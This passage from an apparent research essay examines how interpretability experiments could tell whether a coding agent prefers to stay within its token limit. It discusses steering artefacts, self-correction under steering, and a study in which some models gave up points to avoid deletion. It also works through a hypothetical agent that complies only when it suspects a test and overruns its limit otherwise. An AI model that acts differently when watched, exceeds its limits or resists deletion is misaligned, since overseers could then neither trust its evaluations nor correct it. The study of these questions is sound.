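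*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of intervention methods commonly produce internal states that differ from those in ordinary runs. Sometimes this is harmless, because later layers respond as they would to a normal state. At other times it triggers computations that ordinary runs don't use, and the resulting behaviour is misleading.

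*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, includes a check for unusual states. It measures the distance between the edited activity and the average of normal activity, allowing for how the numbers usually vary together. For two numbers with correlation ρ, let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be how many standard deviations each lies from its average. The distance *D* is then given by

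*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2ρ*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

and the library flags any state with *D* above 2.

In the example, *x* and *y* each have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A low budget with a high forecast has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 1, so *D* is about 1.05. A low budget with a low forecast has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = −1, so *D* is about 3.16 and the library flags it. Only the combination is unusual, since each number is ordinary by itself. This combination occurred in five training runs, so a flag shows that a state is rare, but the network may still reach it.

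The library then classifies a flagged edit as harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference between the two runs, and treats a larger effect as possibly spurious. In the earlier example, a low budget raised the probability of stopping by 80 percentage points in total and by 20 points with the forecast held low. This direct effect is a quarter of the total, so it would count as possibly spurious if the edited state were flagged, as would any direct effect large enough to be interesting.

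A better remedy is to copy activity from real runs in which the prompt gives a low budget and denies any cut-off, because the network reaches those states without interference. The experimenter can also repeat the edit at several strengths. An effect that appears at modest strengths is more credible than one that appears only when activity is many times its normal size. Some published experiments have multiplied features by as much as 15.

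### Models that recover from steering

A model can also undo the effects of steering while it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them toward an unrelated topic at every token. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, although the steering was still on.

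Another language model split each answer into attempts and scored each attempt. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in 3.8% of its 4,877 answers. The other four models, all smaller, did so in less than 1% of theirs. The models also differ in ways other than size, so size may not be the reason.

Without steering, the models made no restarts in 7,892 answers, so steering caused the restarts. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 internal features associated with self-correction. Switching these off reduced recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%, within the margin of error of the original 3.8%.

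To test whether the model was responding to the steering itself or to its own odd text, the researchers had an unsteered copy continue from the opening of a steered answer. The unsteered copy restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. About 95% of the unsteered copy's corrections were improvements, compared with about half of the steered model's. Off-topic text alone is therefore enough to trigger a restart.

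It doesn't fully explain how the steered model then stayed on topic. In 447 recoveries, the text after the correction scored 54.5 for relevance. The steered model scored 30.4 when it instead continued a clean, on-topic passage of the same length, and 8.7 without such a passage. About half of the improvement came from having on-topic text to continue. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from something inside the model that counteracts the steering.

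These results are another reason for a stopping test to measure the probability of stopping before the agent writes anything, since it has no steered text to react to at that point. In a longer run, an agent steered toward "5,000 tokens left" might start its closing note, read a countdown showing 80,000 and go back to work. If this happened in 3.8% of runs, it would barely affect a difference of 20 percentage points. But telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track whenever it went off topic raised its recovery rate to 14.8%, and a coding agent's prompt might well contain a similar instruction.

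The 3.8% also includes only recoveries the model put into words, so it excludes silent corrections like the drift Rulli and colleagues observed. A stopping test therefore needs both repeated readings of the represented budget and a count of runs in which the agent resumes work after announcing it will stop.

### Whether there is a goal to find

The tests so far look for something inside the agent that ranks staying within the limit above overrunning it. An agent may lack this and still behave as though it had it. Whether such an agent has a stopping preference depends on what a goal is.

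One view is that a goal is an internal cause of an agent's choices. Another, associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that an agent has a goal if attributing that goal to it predicts its behaviour well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure, built on Dennett's work, of how well an assumed set of preferences predicts an agent's behaviour.

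Suppose the coding agent made ten choices, each with a probability of 0.9 if it prefers to stay within limits and 0.5 if it is guessing. The choices are then (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357, times more likely under the assumed preference than under guessing. A learned stopping rule that gave the same probabilities would fit the choices equally well. On the predictive view, the two descriptions differ only if their predictions differ somewhere.

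The two views therefore require different evidence. Someone who thinks goals are internal causes would want to find a state that represents the ranking, change it, and see the stopping decision change. Even perfect compliance in every test wouldn't be enough for them. Someone who thinks goals are patterns in behaviour wouldn't need a probe, but would want the preference to predict choices better than any rival description across many situations, including unfamiliar ones with no enforcement.

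The two views differ on an agent with ten thousand separate rules that together keep it within every limit anyone tests. On the first view it has no stopping preference, and on the second it does. If a single ranking governs the agent's choices, an operator has some reason to expect it to respect an untested limit too, but much less reason if the agent follows a collection of rules. Internal evidence is therefore useful even to someone who thinks a goal is only a pattern, because it helps predict what the agent will do in untested cases.

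Arghal and colleagues' experiments show that the two views can be hard to apply. They had GPT-OSS-20B cross fully visible grids. One grid had a key but no door, so the key served no purpose, but the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. This could be a weak goal of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect an association from training, since keys usually mean progress in games.

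They also decoded a rough map of each grid from the model's activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, which suggests that many of the failures came from mistaken beliefs. But the decoded map is approximate, and overall the agent's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one. A coding agent that overruns its token limit could likewise want to stay within it but have miscounted.

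Patching changed the agent's moves only when they patched every layer at once, at the tokens describing the grid or just before the move. Patching a single layer, at the tokens they tried, had no effect. Whatever guides the agent may therefore be spread through the network. A spread-out goal would still be an internal cause, but an experimenter who searched only one layer could wrongly conclude that the agent had no goal.

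A preference may also show up only in certain situations. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which they could score 1, 2 or 3 points. In most versions, choosing 3 brought a penalty, such as reduced computing power, shutdown or deletion, at a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, five showed a coherent trade-off, 17 showed a weak one and 26 showed none. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up points to avoid even the mildest deletion but showed no trade-off for shutdown, so a test that used only shutdown would have missed its avoidance of deletion.

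An aversion to shutdown could also be a way of earning points in later rounds. To check, Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the game with the statement "This is the FINAL round of the game". The results didn't fit a pure strategy of maximising points, but they didn't reveal a consistent preference either. One-digit answers in an artificial game are weak evidence about agents at work, but they suggest that a stopping preference found on coding tasks might be absent when the same model does research or runs a shop. It makes sense to test several kinds of task and limit, and to claim a preference only for those where it appears.

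### When the model recognises the test

A model may also stop because it represents its situation as a test of whether it respects limits, whatever it would do in ordinary use. Arghal and colleagues give this as one reason not to rely on behaviour alone, since a system with the wrong goals could still behave well when that served those goals.

Looking inside the model doesn't remove the problem. Let *e* be the probability the agent assigns to being in a test, and *k* the extra penalty it attaches to overrunning in one. If it expects no halt, continuing is worth *G* − *c* − *ek*. Suppose an agent has *G* = 5, *k* = 7 and no stopping preference, so *c* = 0. When it is 90% sure that it is in a test, continuing is worth 5 − 6.3 = −1.3, the same as for the agent with a strong stopping preference. In ordinary use, with *e* at 0.1, continuing is worth 4.3 and the agent overruns.

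During the test, an accurate probe would show that the agent predicts a low chance of being halted and assigns a negative value to continuing, and lowering the agent's internal representation of its budget would make it stop. These results would correctly describe the agent during the test but would be misleading as a guide to its behavior in deployment.

Schulz and Scheuber raise a related worry that a language model may respond to a description of an experiment as its training text suggests a subject would. They propose asking models from other developers to predict the result. When they tried this on a study that had reported anxiety in GPT-4 after it read traumatic stories, three such models predicted both the rise in its anxiety score and the fall after relaxation exercises. An experimenter could ask for similar predictions about an agent that learns its limit is not enforced. If the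 predictions came true, the agent might only be continuing familiar text. Internal edits have an advantage here because the prompt stays the same in every condition, so its wording can't explain differences between them.

They don't have the same advantage against a model that already suspects a test, since it may suspect one in every condition. The experimenter would have to treat that suspicion as another represented quantity, train a probe for it, and lower it while holding the budget and forecast fixed. In the example, lowering the suspicion *e* from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the value of continuing from −1.3 to 4.3, so the agent starts working again. An agent with a stopping preference of *c* = 6.3 and no special concern about tests would still stop.

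The model might notice the edit and infer that it is being tested. McKenzie and colleagues cite research in which models sometimes detected artificial changes to their activity, and they leave open how models respond to steering toward evaluation-aware behaviour. Records from ordinary use offer a partial check. If a cut-off fails by accident and the agent learns of it only from an error message, the agent has fewer reasons to treat the situation as a test.
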